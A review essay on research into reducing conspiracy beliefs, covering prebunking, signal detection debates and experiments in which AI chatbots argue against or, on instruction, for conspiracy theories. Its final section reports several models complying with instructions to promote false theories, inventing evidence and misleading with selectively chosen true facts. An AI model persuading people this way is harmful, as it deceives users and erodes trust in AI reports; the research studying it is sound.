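Most of that research concerned ordinary political claims, and conspiracy theories might be harder to correct. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants. The studies included 48 comparisons, a few of which tested ways to increase belief. By the review's count, 21 treatments changed people's beliefs, most only slightly.

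The review measures effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The last column of the table converts d into the percentage of treated people who would believe less than the average untreated person, if scores follow a bell curve. For a treatment with no effect, that percentage would be 50.

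| Treatment | Effect (d) | Share believing less than the untreated average |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments against a theory, given before people hear it | −0.10 to 1.31 | 46–90% |
| Three-month university course on pseudoscience | 1.07 | 86% |
| Prompts to resist persuasion | 0.30 to 0.56 | 62–71% |
| Exercises meant to encourage analytical thinking | −0.02 to 0.49 | 49–69% |
| Tasks meant to give people a sense of control | −0.13 to 0.49 | 45–69% |
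| Counterarguments based on facts and logic | 0.13 to 0.37 | 55–64% |
| Ridicule of believers | 0.11 to 0.20 | 54–58% |
| Appeals to empathy | 0.05 to 0.10 | 52–54% |

The two largest effects of arguing in advance, 1.31 and 0.91, come from a single experiment in which people received either facts against a theory or an explanation of its faulty logic before they encountered the theory. Nobody can do this for a user who already believes the moon landings were faked. For an assistant talking to that user, the effects of counterarguments are more relevant, and they are small.

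Some participants in the same experiment were told beforehand that the message was meant to change their beliefs. This warning removed much of the effect, and at one point O'Mahony and colleagues say it removed nearly all of it. A method that stops working once people know about it looks more like treating them as targets than giving them reasons. But people can reasonably trust a message less when they learn that its author wants something from them.

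The review's abstract ranks analytical and critical thinking first, but its figures support this only for the university course, not for the short exercises. Four of the five exercises come from one paper. Some of them used a hard-to-read font, on the theory that it makes readers think harder, but other researchers have failed to confirm that such fonts help people notice trick questions. The university course lasted three months. An ordinary course on research methods had no significant effect.

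If unmet needs sustain conspiracy beliefs, meeting a need should weaken them. Tasks meant to give people a sense of control had mixed results, which fits the weak correlation in surveys between feeling in control and conspiracy belief. Ridicule did slightly better than empathy, but both effects were so small that the difference means little. Three research groups produced half of the studies, and hardly any studies measured whether an effect lasted.

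A larger meta-analysis by Stasielowicz is more favourable to counterarguments. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*, results varied widely, but treatments that checked specific claims, such as dates, timelines and numbers, tended to work better than general encouragement to be sceptical. Stasielowicz also warns that some treatments seemed to strengthen belief. O'Mahony and colleagues list three such cases, all with effects of 0.13 or less, but some small studies of an ineffective treatment will show effects like that by chance. *Fighting fire with fire* (2025), which tests a new form of prebunking, calls the overall results of these reviews "modest and mixed".

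If specific evidence works best, a prepared text is at a disadvantage because its author has to guess which points matter to the reader. A leaflet explaining why the flag seems to wave will do little to persuade someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the photos show no stars. The fixed lists of facts that some AI trials later used for comparison have the same weakness.

### How prebunking works

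A typical prebunking message has three steps. For the moon hoax, it might go like this:

1. **A warning.** Some people will try to convince you that NASA faked the moon landings, and their videos can be persuasive.
2. **A weakened example.** They may say that the flag ripples although the moon has no wind.
3. **A refutation.** A pole holds out the top edge of the flag, and the ripples are creases from packing.

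This protects people against one claim. Other messages teach people to recognise a misleading technique, in the hope that they will resist future claims that use it.

*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three videos of the second kind on nearly 20,000 people aged 45 and over. The videos dealt with scapegoating, taking information out of context, and discrediting opponents through personal attacks. Google, its unit Jigsaw and the non-profit Moonshot made them for the European elections of June 2024, and some of the researchers worked for Jigsaw or Moonshot. Each participant watched one of the videos or, in the control group, highlights of the footballer Lionel Messi's career.

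Participants then judged short statements and headlines. One manipulative item was a claim that an economist shouldn't be trusted about inflation because the economist had been fined for reckless driving. Its harmless counterpart was a headline about economists explaining how recessions occur. People who had watched the relevant 50-second video rated the manipulative items as slightly more manipulative than the control group did, and rated the harmless items about the same. The gap between their two ratings was 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations wider than the control group's, or roughly 0.15 to 0.3 of a point on a seven-point scale. Of the 20-second versions, only the one about personal attacks widened the gap.

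The experiment's largest effects, 0.20 to 0.38 for the longer videos, come from a second task, in which people named the technique in each item or chose "none of the above". The score is the share of manipulative items people got right minus the share of harmless items they got right. This makes the figures misleading, because mistaking harmless items for manipulative ones raises the score. The videos made this mistake more common. After the scapegoating video, people correctly identified roughly 14 percentage points more of the manipulative items but 8 points fewer of the harmless ones.

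Some of the techniques are also legitimate in other settings. A fine for reckless driving is no reason to doubt what someone says about inflation, but funding from tobacco companies is a good reason to doubt a study of smoking. People who learn to distrust all personal attacks may ignore useful evidence about whom to trust.

The campaign itself, which reached more than 120 million YouTube users, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. Google's surveys of viewers found an average improvement of 1.53 percent, which Biddlestone and colleagues estimate corresponds to about 9 percent in a laboratory. If the survey result means that 1.53 percent more viewers could recognise a technique, that would be about 1.8 million people, at little cost per person. But recognising a technique in a survey is very different from rejecting a false belief, and the surveys do not show how long the improvement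 lasted.

### Better judgement or general suspicion

Someone who has learned to catch more false headlines may have become a better judge of headlines, or may just be calling more of them false. Suppose a person judges 100 false headlines and 100 true ones before and after training:

| | False headlines called false | True headlines called false |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 |
| After training that improves judgement | 75 | 20 |
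| After training that only increases suspicion | 75 | 34 |

Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory. Discrimination is the ability to tell true items from false ones, while response bias is a general tendency to answer one way. In the last row, the person's discrimination is the same as before training, assuming that the apparent truth of true and false headlines follows bell curves of equal width. Counting only the false headlines people caught would not distinguish the two kinds of training.

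Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this method to five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that expose players to common misinformation techniques. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not help players tell them apart. Instead, players became more inclined to call everything false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting true information can do more harm than believing false information, since someone who rejects good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may be in more danger than someone who thinks phone masts cause the disease.

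Suspicion does more harm when less of the news people see is false. If 5 of every 100 headlines are false, the suspicious person in the table catches about one more false headline than before and rejects 13 more true ones. Most people may already be too suspicious. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries. They found that people told true news from false quite well, but were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. They found no evidence that people's ability to tell the two apart depended on whether the news suited their politics.

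Supporters of prebunking replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but notes that all the data come from the research group's own experiments. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more of them will not remove it. Stafford also points to a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data and found more suspicion but no better discrimination.

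*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* directly contradicts the reply. It pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call items false but no better at telling true from false. The results for the European videos fall between the two positions, since people rated harmless items no more harshly but more often saw a technique in them. The safest reading is that prebunking helps people recognise the techniques it teaches and makes at least some people too suspicious, but independent researchers have not yet shown that it improves judgement in general.

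In the same pooled analysis, paying people for correct answers helped them tell true from false news without making them more suspicious. Perhaps many people can already do this when they make the effort, as Pennycook and Rand's work on careless thinking implies. Payment might also lead people to guess differently, or to stop giving answers they don't believe, and Nyhan warns that studies of payment have not separated these explanations.

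## Experiments in which an AI argues against a belief with evidence

Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed partly because they did not address each person's reasons for believing a theory. An AI can ask for those reasons and respond to them. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, some of it wrong, and can out-argue a sceptic who has never looked into it, but an AI model can draw on material about nearly every well-known theory.

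### The 2024 experiments

Costello and colleagues ran their first experiment in January 2024 with Americans from an online survey panel. It had four steps:

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence that had led them to it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a model made by OpenAI, condensed this into one sentence, and the participant rated how sure they were that the sentence was true.
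3. The participant had three rounds of conversation with the model. In the treatment group, it argued against the theory. In the control group, it discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats make better pets than dogs.
4. The participant rated the sentence again.

All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Conversations averaged a little over eight minutes, and the AI's replies often ran to hundreds of words. The analysis excluded people who initially rated their belief in their theory below 50 out of 100, since they did not really believe it.

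In the original article, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In a second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief in the treatment groups fell by about a fifth, so someone who began at 80 would typically have ended near 64. In the first experiment, 27 percent of the treatment group ended below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The AI also lowered belief in theories tied to strong political loyalties, by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 election and 11.8 points for theories about the COVID-19 pandemic. One participant, who had discussed the Illuminati, a supposed secret society that runs the world, called the AI's reply "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense".

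An AI can win an argument by inventing evidence, so Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims from a sample of the conversations. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true and one misleading.

Participants in the first experiment also rated 15 popular theories before and after the conversation. Belief in the theories the AI had not discussed fell by about 3 points in the treatment group and rose by 1 to 2 points in the control group, a difference of about 4.7 points. The difference was about 6 points for theories the participant had believed at the start.

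About 1 percent of participants named a theory that is true, such as MK-Ultra, a CIA programme of mind-control experiments. The AI argued against these theories too, but belief in them rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group. People who respond to good evidence should resist bad arguments in this way, but with so few cases, the margin of error ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

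### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In June 2026 *Science*, the journal that published the article, issued an editorial expression of concern, a warning about possible problems that the editors are still looking into. Phelan's summary in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* gives two causes. The published analysis did not screen out participants the way the article described, and a code-merging error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. These problems made it hard to reproduce some of the article's exact figures. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size.

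In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the original backfire study, reports that he reproduced the results with students in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. This outside support is more reassuring than a reanalysis because errors in the old dataset can't affect data from new participants.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 29 September 2026, as a new version of the archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The first experiment now has 748 participants instead of 774, and the two experiments together have 2,094 instead of 2,190. Of these, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The archive's summary still describes a fall of about 20 percent that lasted two months. It does not give the falls in points,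 so the figures of 16.8 and 12.3 still come from the original article and may change slightly. *Science* had apparently not published a correction by early December 2026.

### Which part of the conversation changes minds

The AI supplies facts, but it is also polite and patient, talks with people at length, and may seem to have no stake in the answer. Any of these could explain the effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues compared the standard conversation with seven variations, each testing a different explanation.

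| Change to the experiment | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | People trust the AI because it seems neutral |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | A friendly setting makes people less defensive |
| They told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them | The AI succeeds through persuasive skill |
| They told the AI to be brief, which roughly halved its replies | Long replies overwhelm people or wear them down |
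| They asked for the first rating before people set out their evidence | Explaining a belief affects the first rating |
| They left people's own evidence out of the sentence they rated | People give up a piece of evidence but keep the theory |
| They told the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments | People respond to something other than reasons |

Only the last change substantially reduced the effect. In the 2025 version of the paper, with 1,297 participants, Costello and colleagues reported that the AI had no effect without counterevidence. In the November 2026 version, with 1,290 participants in this experiment, they report only that the effect was much smaller, so something besides evidence may have contributed.

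The other six results also don't rule out smaller influences. Costello and colleagues made the groups large enough to have a good chance of detecting a change that halved the effect, but they could easily have missed the influence of politeness if it accounted for only a fifth. The result for the version without evidence is also harder to interpret, because the AI still said that the theory was false. People may have found it evasive or irritating to hear that they were wrong without hearing why.

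In earlier research on prepared messages, people who knew that a message was meant to change their beliefs were much less affected by it. But the same knowledge made no clear difference when an AI answered people's own reasons. Perhaps people rely less on a speaker's motives when they have a specific answer to judge.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who people think they are talking to. They had 955 people talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by a similar amount in both groups, and a more human-sounding style made no difference either. The deception only partly worked. Among participants told to expect an expert, 45 percent later described the speaker in a way that showed they thought it was human, while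 21 percent suspected an AI.

Boissin and colleagues also compared conspiracy theories with other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims. Confidence fell by 10 points for the conspiracy theories and by 5 for the others. If psychological needs made conspiracy theories unusually resistant to evidence, confidence in them should have fallen less. But the comparison is not a fair test, because only people who had not named a conspiracy theory discussed the other beliefs. The experiment also had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so some of the fall may have occurred because people chosen for a high first rating tend to give a slightly lower one the second time, whatever happens in between. This probably explains little of the fall, since ratings in the 2024 control groups dropped by only 1 to 3 percent.

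Conspiracy theories tied to prejudice seem especially hard to correct with facts. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (January 2025) with 1,224 Americans who accepted at least one antisemitic theory. One group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and a second discussed working from home. A third group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation and 9.3 points more than the warning. The warning alone therefore accounted for about 4 of the 13.1 points, and the arguments for the rest.

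Participants' reasons for believing these theories varied greatly. One theory, the "Great Replacement", holds that a plot is under way to replace white Christians with other groups. Sixty percent of the claims people made in support of it were unique to one participant, so no leaflet could answer them all.

The conversation did not improve the average participant's opinion of Jews. Among the 266 who began with an unfavourable opinion, however, it raised ratings by 7 points more than the unrelated conversation did. At least some of their hostility seems to have depended on the false belief, which was therefore more than an excuse for it.

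Adapting an argument to the listener's values may not add much, though Levy recommends messengers who share the audience's values. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. In one treatment the AI tailored its information to the person's claim, and in another it also appealed to their values. Both worked better than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and neither clearly worked better than the other.

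### Conversation compared with text

If people are responding to evidence, they may not need a conversation to get it. Altay and colleagues reported in 2022 that a chatbot explaining why genetically modified food is safe did no better than a list of the same arguments. Their chatbot predated ChatGPT and could not write new answers for each person, so the list gave readers much the same information.

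The newer version of *Just the Facts* includes a more direct test with a much more capable model, GPT-5.2. Costello and colleagues gave 364 believers a single message that replied to their stated reasons, while 336 had a full conversation and 203 talked about something unrelated. The single message also changed belief scores, and the chance to reply, object and hear more seems to have added little to that change.

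Text can also succeed where earlier corrections failed if it contains enough information. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes a treatment that gave people many accurate and balanced facts about elections. The treatment durably raised Republicans' confidence in US elections, including their belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud, which previous fact-based treatments had not done.

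A generic list of facts can still lower belief less than a conversation does. In the experiments on the attack on Trump and the killing of Kirk, some participants read 15 fact-checked statements about the event, with sources. Belief fell by about 6 points more among those who talked to an AI instead. But the AI differed from the list in two ways, since it went back and forth with each person and also answered that person's own suspicions. Together with the single-message result, this suggests that answering a person's reasons matters more than the back-and-forth.

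Most users will not sit through three long rounds of argument with an assistant, but one reply that explains why the sky in the Apollo photos has no stars may change a user's belief about the moon landings as much as a long debate. Unlike a single message, though, a conversation lets the user point out that the assistant has misunderstood them or made a mistake, a benefit that belief scores do not measure.

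### Theories about events that have just happened

People have spent decades answering old conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested whether an AI could reduce belief in new ones before anyone had assembled such answers. The first experiment began three days after the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024 and included 472 people who suspected a plot. The second began six days after Kirk's death in September 2025 and included 1,042. In both, participants had at least five rounds of conversation with a version of Google's Gemini.

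Participants' belief in their own theories fell by about 7 points more than it did among people who debated cats and dogs, roughly half the effect found in the 2024 experiments. The shortage of facts may explain the difference, but the experiments also used different models and theories.

The AI adapted its arguments to how much information was available. After the attempt on Trump's life, almost no information about the gunman's motives was public. The share of the AI's sentences that used facts and logic was about 10 percentage points lower than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. The AI more often stressed how much was still unknown, recommended credible sources and asked questions. After Kirk's death, more information was available, and the AI argued much as it did about older theories, though it said more about the harm conspiracy theories can do.

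An appeal to caution can be a good argument. If nobody knows why a gunman acted, a person who is 80 percent sure of a plot should probably be less sure. But that ignorance is no reason to trust the authorities more. Participants' trust in the official explanation of the attempt on Trump did not clearly rise, which is what one would hope if they had followed the argument. Trust in the official account of Kirk's death rose by 5 points compared with the unrelated conversation, though not clearly more than among people who read the list.

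An AI can also be wrong about recent news, so it should look up a recent event before correcting people about it. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, Gemini told the participant that he had not been murdered, presumably because its training data came from before his death. Excluding these conversations did not materially change the immediate results.

The researchers later asked the same people about new events, with mixed results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police found another gunman on his property. People who had talked to the AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this incident would stay hidden. After Kirk's death, the researchers asked about an attack on a church in Michigan and found that the earlier conversation had made no detectable difference. The conversation seemed to lower belief in other popular theories by 3.3 points, but this effect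 was not significant after the researchers adjusted for who had come back to answer.

The table shows how much further belief fell after a debunking conversation than in each comparison group.

| Experiment | Comparison group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | Unrelated conversation | 16.8 |
| Costello and colleagues, second experiment | Unrelated conversation | 12.3 |
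| Rabb and colleagues | Unrelated conversation | 13.1 |
| Rabb and colleagues | Bare warning | 9.3 |
| Attempt on Trump | Unrelated conversation | 7.0 |
| Attempt on Trump | List of facts | 5.6 |
| Killing of Kirk | Unrelated conversation | 7.5 |
| Killing of Kirk | List of facts | 6.5 |

### Who changes their mind, and for how long

The 2024 conversations had less effect on people who cared most about their theory. Among those who called it extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, though the true figure could be from almost nothing to 11 points. The effect was 9.1 points among people who accepted nearly all of the 15 popular theories. People who trusted AI and institutions more were easier to persuade. Still, Costello and colleagues estimated that the AI lowered belief by 7 to 21 points in every subgroup they examined.

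A person may care about a theory because it meets a need, and resist evidence against it for that reason. But someone who cares about a theory has probably also read more about it and based more of their other beliefs on it, so after one good answer they still have many other reasons to believe it. The smaller effect is compatible with both views of false belief.

The later trials had different results for strong believers. *Dialogues on Democracy* found that belief fell most among Republicans who were surest of election fraud, while Rabb and colleagues found a weaker effect among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories. The results may differ partly because the trials measured commitment differently. A person who starts at 95 on a single claim has more room to fall than one who starts at 55, whereas a person who accepts several related theories can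 use each to support the others.

Estimates of how long the change lasts also differ. In the first 2024 experiment, belief was no higher after ten days or two months than just after the conversation. Some participants did not return for the follow-ups, but if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the difference from the control group would still have been 12.7 points.

Rabb and colleagues estimated that about half of the initial change was left after a month. Average belief in the debunking group fell from 82 to 67 after the conversation and was 70 a month later, so most people had not returned to their old view. But belief in the control group had also drifted down by then, so some of the debunking group's drop would have happened without the conversation.

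Costello and colleagues also released their system to the public as a website called DebunkBot. Its visitors were unrepresentative of the country. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) found that 68 percent of those who gave their politics leaned Democratic, and that more of them had a doctorate than had only finished high school. After the conversation, 61 percent were less sure of the theory they had described, 23 percent had not changed and 17 percent were more sure. The most common pair of confidence ratings was 100 before and 100 after.

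These figures are hard to interpret. The site had no control group, some visitors were plainly joking, and about a third asked the researchers not to use their data. Dollman points out that people suspicious enough to withhold their data are the ones researchers would most like to study. The site's name and its invitation to test one's beliefs against an AI may also have encouraged visitors to treat the exchange as a contest.

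Dollman's own conversation with the bot, about the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, suggests how the bot could be improved. It wrote long, general replies and responded to whichever points Dollman raised. It gave its most convincing evidence only when Dollman asked for the fact most damaging to the theory. Whether the virus came from a laboratory is still an open question, yet the bot was instructed to argue people out of this theory just as it was for others.

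In at least one trial, an AI's brief rebuttals left most people with much the same views as before, even though it was civil and addressed each person's own belief. The AI sometimes made unsupported claims and didn't follow its instructions, which may have made participants trust it less.

### How far this supports the reasoner view

The main experiments reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which should not have happened if psychological needs made believers immune to evidence. Removing the evidence weakened the effect far more than any other change the researchers tried. These results are good evidence that many believers respond to reasons, but weaker evidence that they respond as strongly as they should.

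In Bayesian terms, the person whose belief falls from 80 to 64 treated the conversation as only a little over twice as likely if their theory was false as if it was true. That would be reasonable if the theory were hard to judge or they had doubts about the AI. It is a small response if the AI has just explained why the flag ripples and the sky has no stars, and has pointed to the rock samples and other evidence. Distrust and motivated reasoning could each limit the response, and we can't tell from belief scores which of them did.

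In the first 2024 experiment, nearly three quarters of those who argued with the AI still rated their theory at 50 or above. For most people, the conversation weakened the belief without overturning it. Someone who is less sure may still be more open to the next good argument, or less likely to spread the theory. After the second experiment, people in the treatment group were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, but they were not clearly less willing to join a protest supporting it.

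The participants were also unusually willing to listen. They had joined survey panels for money, written out their reasons and agreed to talk to an AI. Of the 8,274 people Boissin and colleagues recruited, 1,997 finished the study. In the experiment about the assassination attempt on Trump, 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with 3 in the unrelated one. The researchers treated these people's beliefs as unchanged, but they could not account for believers who would never have started. An assistant's users differ from both groups. Some ask about a theory because they already doubt it, while others want help defending it.

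Participants might also have lowered their ratings because they could tell what the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Rabb and colleagues argue that their bare warning would have created the same pressure, yet it moved people far less. This answer is only partial, since several minutes of argument give a much stronger hint than one sentence. *Just the Facts* provides a better one. People who talked to an AI that offered no evidence could see its goal just as clearly, but their beliefs changed much less. If participants were trying to please the researchers, telling them the AI's goal in advance should have made the effect larger, but it did not. A demand effect is also less likely to explain ratings given two months later, because few people would remember what the researchers had wanted.

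Trust is harder to separate from evidence. Nobody could check hundreds of words of claims in eight minutes, so participants mostly had to take the AI's word for its facts, as Levy says people nearly always do with testimony. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, as the reasoner view would predict. But relying on the AI's word also left participants vulnerable to whatever it told them, and Costello and colleagues found that the same method can raise belief in conspiracy theories.

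Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the label made no difference in the experiments with false labels but could matter in other settings. Many people would trust either of the two labels used, an AI and an expert. A believer who thinks NASA's experts are part of the plot might react very differently to one of them.

Other researchers have found that the source does matter. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) report that chatbots reduced these beliefs "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". None of them belonged to the 2024 group, which makes the reduction itself more convincing. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who had reason to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive. They also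 became less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, and somewhat less trusting of chatbots in general. So an assistant known for taking sides may lose the attention of the people it most needs to reach, however good its evidence is.

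## Experiments in which an AI argues for false claims

When an AI argues against a conspiracy theory, the evidence is usually on its side. Trials in which an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories therefore cannot show whether people respond to good reasons or to anything that looks like a good reason. To find out, researchers have to test an AI that argues for false claims too. If people can tell good arguments from bad ones, the AI should be much less persuasive when its claims are false.

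### Arguing for and against the same theories

In four experiments on promoting conspiracies, Costello and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they had rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In all but the third experiment, the AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence for its assigned side.

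In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. Their average belief at the start was 55. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the AI argued for it, and the gap between those two changes could easily be due to chance. On average, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

It may have helped with the largest changes. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16 percent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The AI could persuade many people that a theory might be true, but it more often got people to give one up almost completely. Perhaps true evidence is more often decisive than invented evidence. For example, the argument from the ripples in the moon flag loses most of its force once someone knows that a pole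 ran along the top.

Participants in the first two experiments liked the misleading AI better than the AI that argued against the theory. They rated its arguments as stronger, its information as newer to them and its manner as more collaborative, and they thought it no more biased. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. (A later passage that pools all four experiments reports the opposite for these ratings, but its labels are probably reversed, because the paper's abstract and discussion agree with the figures for the separate experiments.) Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against one was challenging their judgement. Most people have probably also heard less of the detailed case for a conspiracy theory than of the case against it.

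Afterwards, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then went through the false claims with each of them. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The new beliefs were easy to reverse, but the conditions were ideal because the correction came within minutes, from a system that had the whole earlier conversation. People outside an experiment seldom learn that an AI has misled them. The result also doesn't show whether participants were responding to the rebuttals or to the news of the deception, though either would be a good reason to reconsider.

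### Misleading people with true facts

In the second experiment, the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of the conversations in which the researchers told it to, and belief rose by 11.9 points. For the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief then rose by only 4.6 points, while arguing against a theory still lowered it by 11.0 points. The share of false claims in the AI's case for the theories fell from 23 to 6 percent.

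Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the AI did not promote the theory. This happened about 15 percent of the time, often because the AI began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, it still had 64 percent of the effect it had in the second experiment.

An AI can mislead people with true statements by choosing which ones to make. Someone arguing that the moon landings were faked could say that NASA probably erased its original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, that the US government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, that the same government lied about Watergate, and that nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. A fact-checker would find each of these statements true, but the argument leaves out the surviving copies of the broadcast and the rock samples.

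Costello and colleagues call this paltering. In the second experiment, even the quarter of conversations in which the AI argued for a false claim using the most accurate statements raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the others. Requiring each of an assistant's statements to be true is therefore worthwhile but not enough. The overall impression must also be accurate, which is harder to check.

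The third experiment is weaker evidence than the other three because the researchers did not register its analysis in advance. They also describe the instruction as a proof of concept, and anyone who wanted to mislead people could leave it out.

### Models that refuse

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The table compares the results for these models and the GPT-4o versions when the researchers told each model to argue for a theory.

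| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, almost no safeguards | 97% | +13.6 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | +11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 85% | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

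When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and declined outright in another 15.6 percent. Its developer had evidently found a way to make a capable model resist such instructions. The other three models mostly complied, regardless of their developers' rules on honesty.

Making more false claims did not obviously make a model more persuasive. A much smaller share of Claude's claims than of Gemini's were false, but Claude raised belief more. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much, but it fits the finding that accurate facts can mislead.

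Participants in this experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Among those who heard the case for it, willingness to post in favour rose by about 9 points after a conversation with Claude or Grok, a rise that could be due to chance, and did not clearly change after one with Gemini. Even counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, arguing against a theory had about three times as much effect on what people would post as arguing for it.

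This difference was just as large among people whose own belief had not moved towards the AI's side. People may believe a claim slightly more on an AI's word but not be ready to vouch for it in public, where being wrong could damage their reputation. This is sensible, because someone who repeats a claim becomes a source for others. However, nobody posted anything, so the result only covers what people said they would do.

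### Many claims, fewer of them true

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) looked for what might give a misleading AI its influence, if not its false claims. They studied more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 models tried to change British adults' opinions on 707 political issues.

Researchers gave the models different instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing them to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Appealing to moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring the argument to the person never added more than a point. The number of checkable claims the AI made mattered most, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3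 points more persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the same pattern in human persuaders, and found that AI did no better than expert humans once researchers limited how much it could write.

Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation and 62 percent of them were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims and 78 percent accuracy under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but the accurate share of its claims was about 13 percentage points lower. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

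The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims, probably because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the total number of claims was held constant.

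More persuasive models are not always less accurate, though. Among models with identical conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But accuracy fell when people trained or instructed a model to persuade. A company that wants its assistant to win arguments, even for true conclusions, should therefore expect it to make more errors.

Style matters as well as quantity. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave 477 people a wrong answer from a supposed health assistant, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, apparently because it seemed less like a machine. Since everyone received false information, the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style helps falsehoods more than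 truths, but the style does not make an answer more likely to be true.

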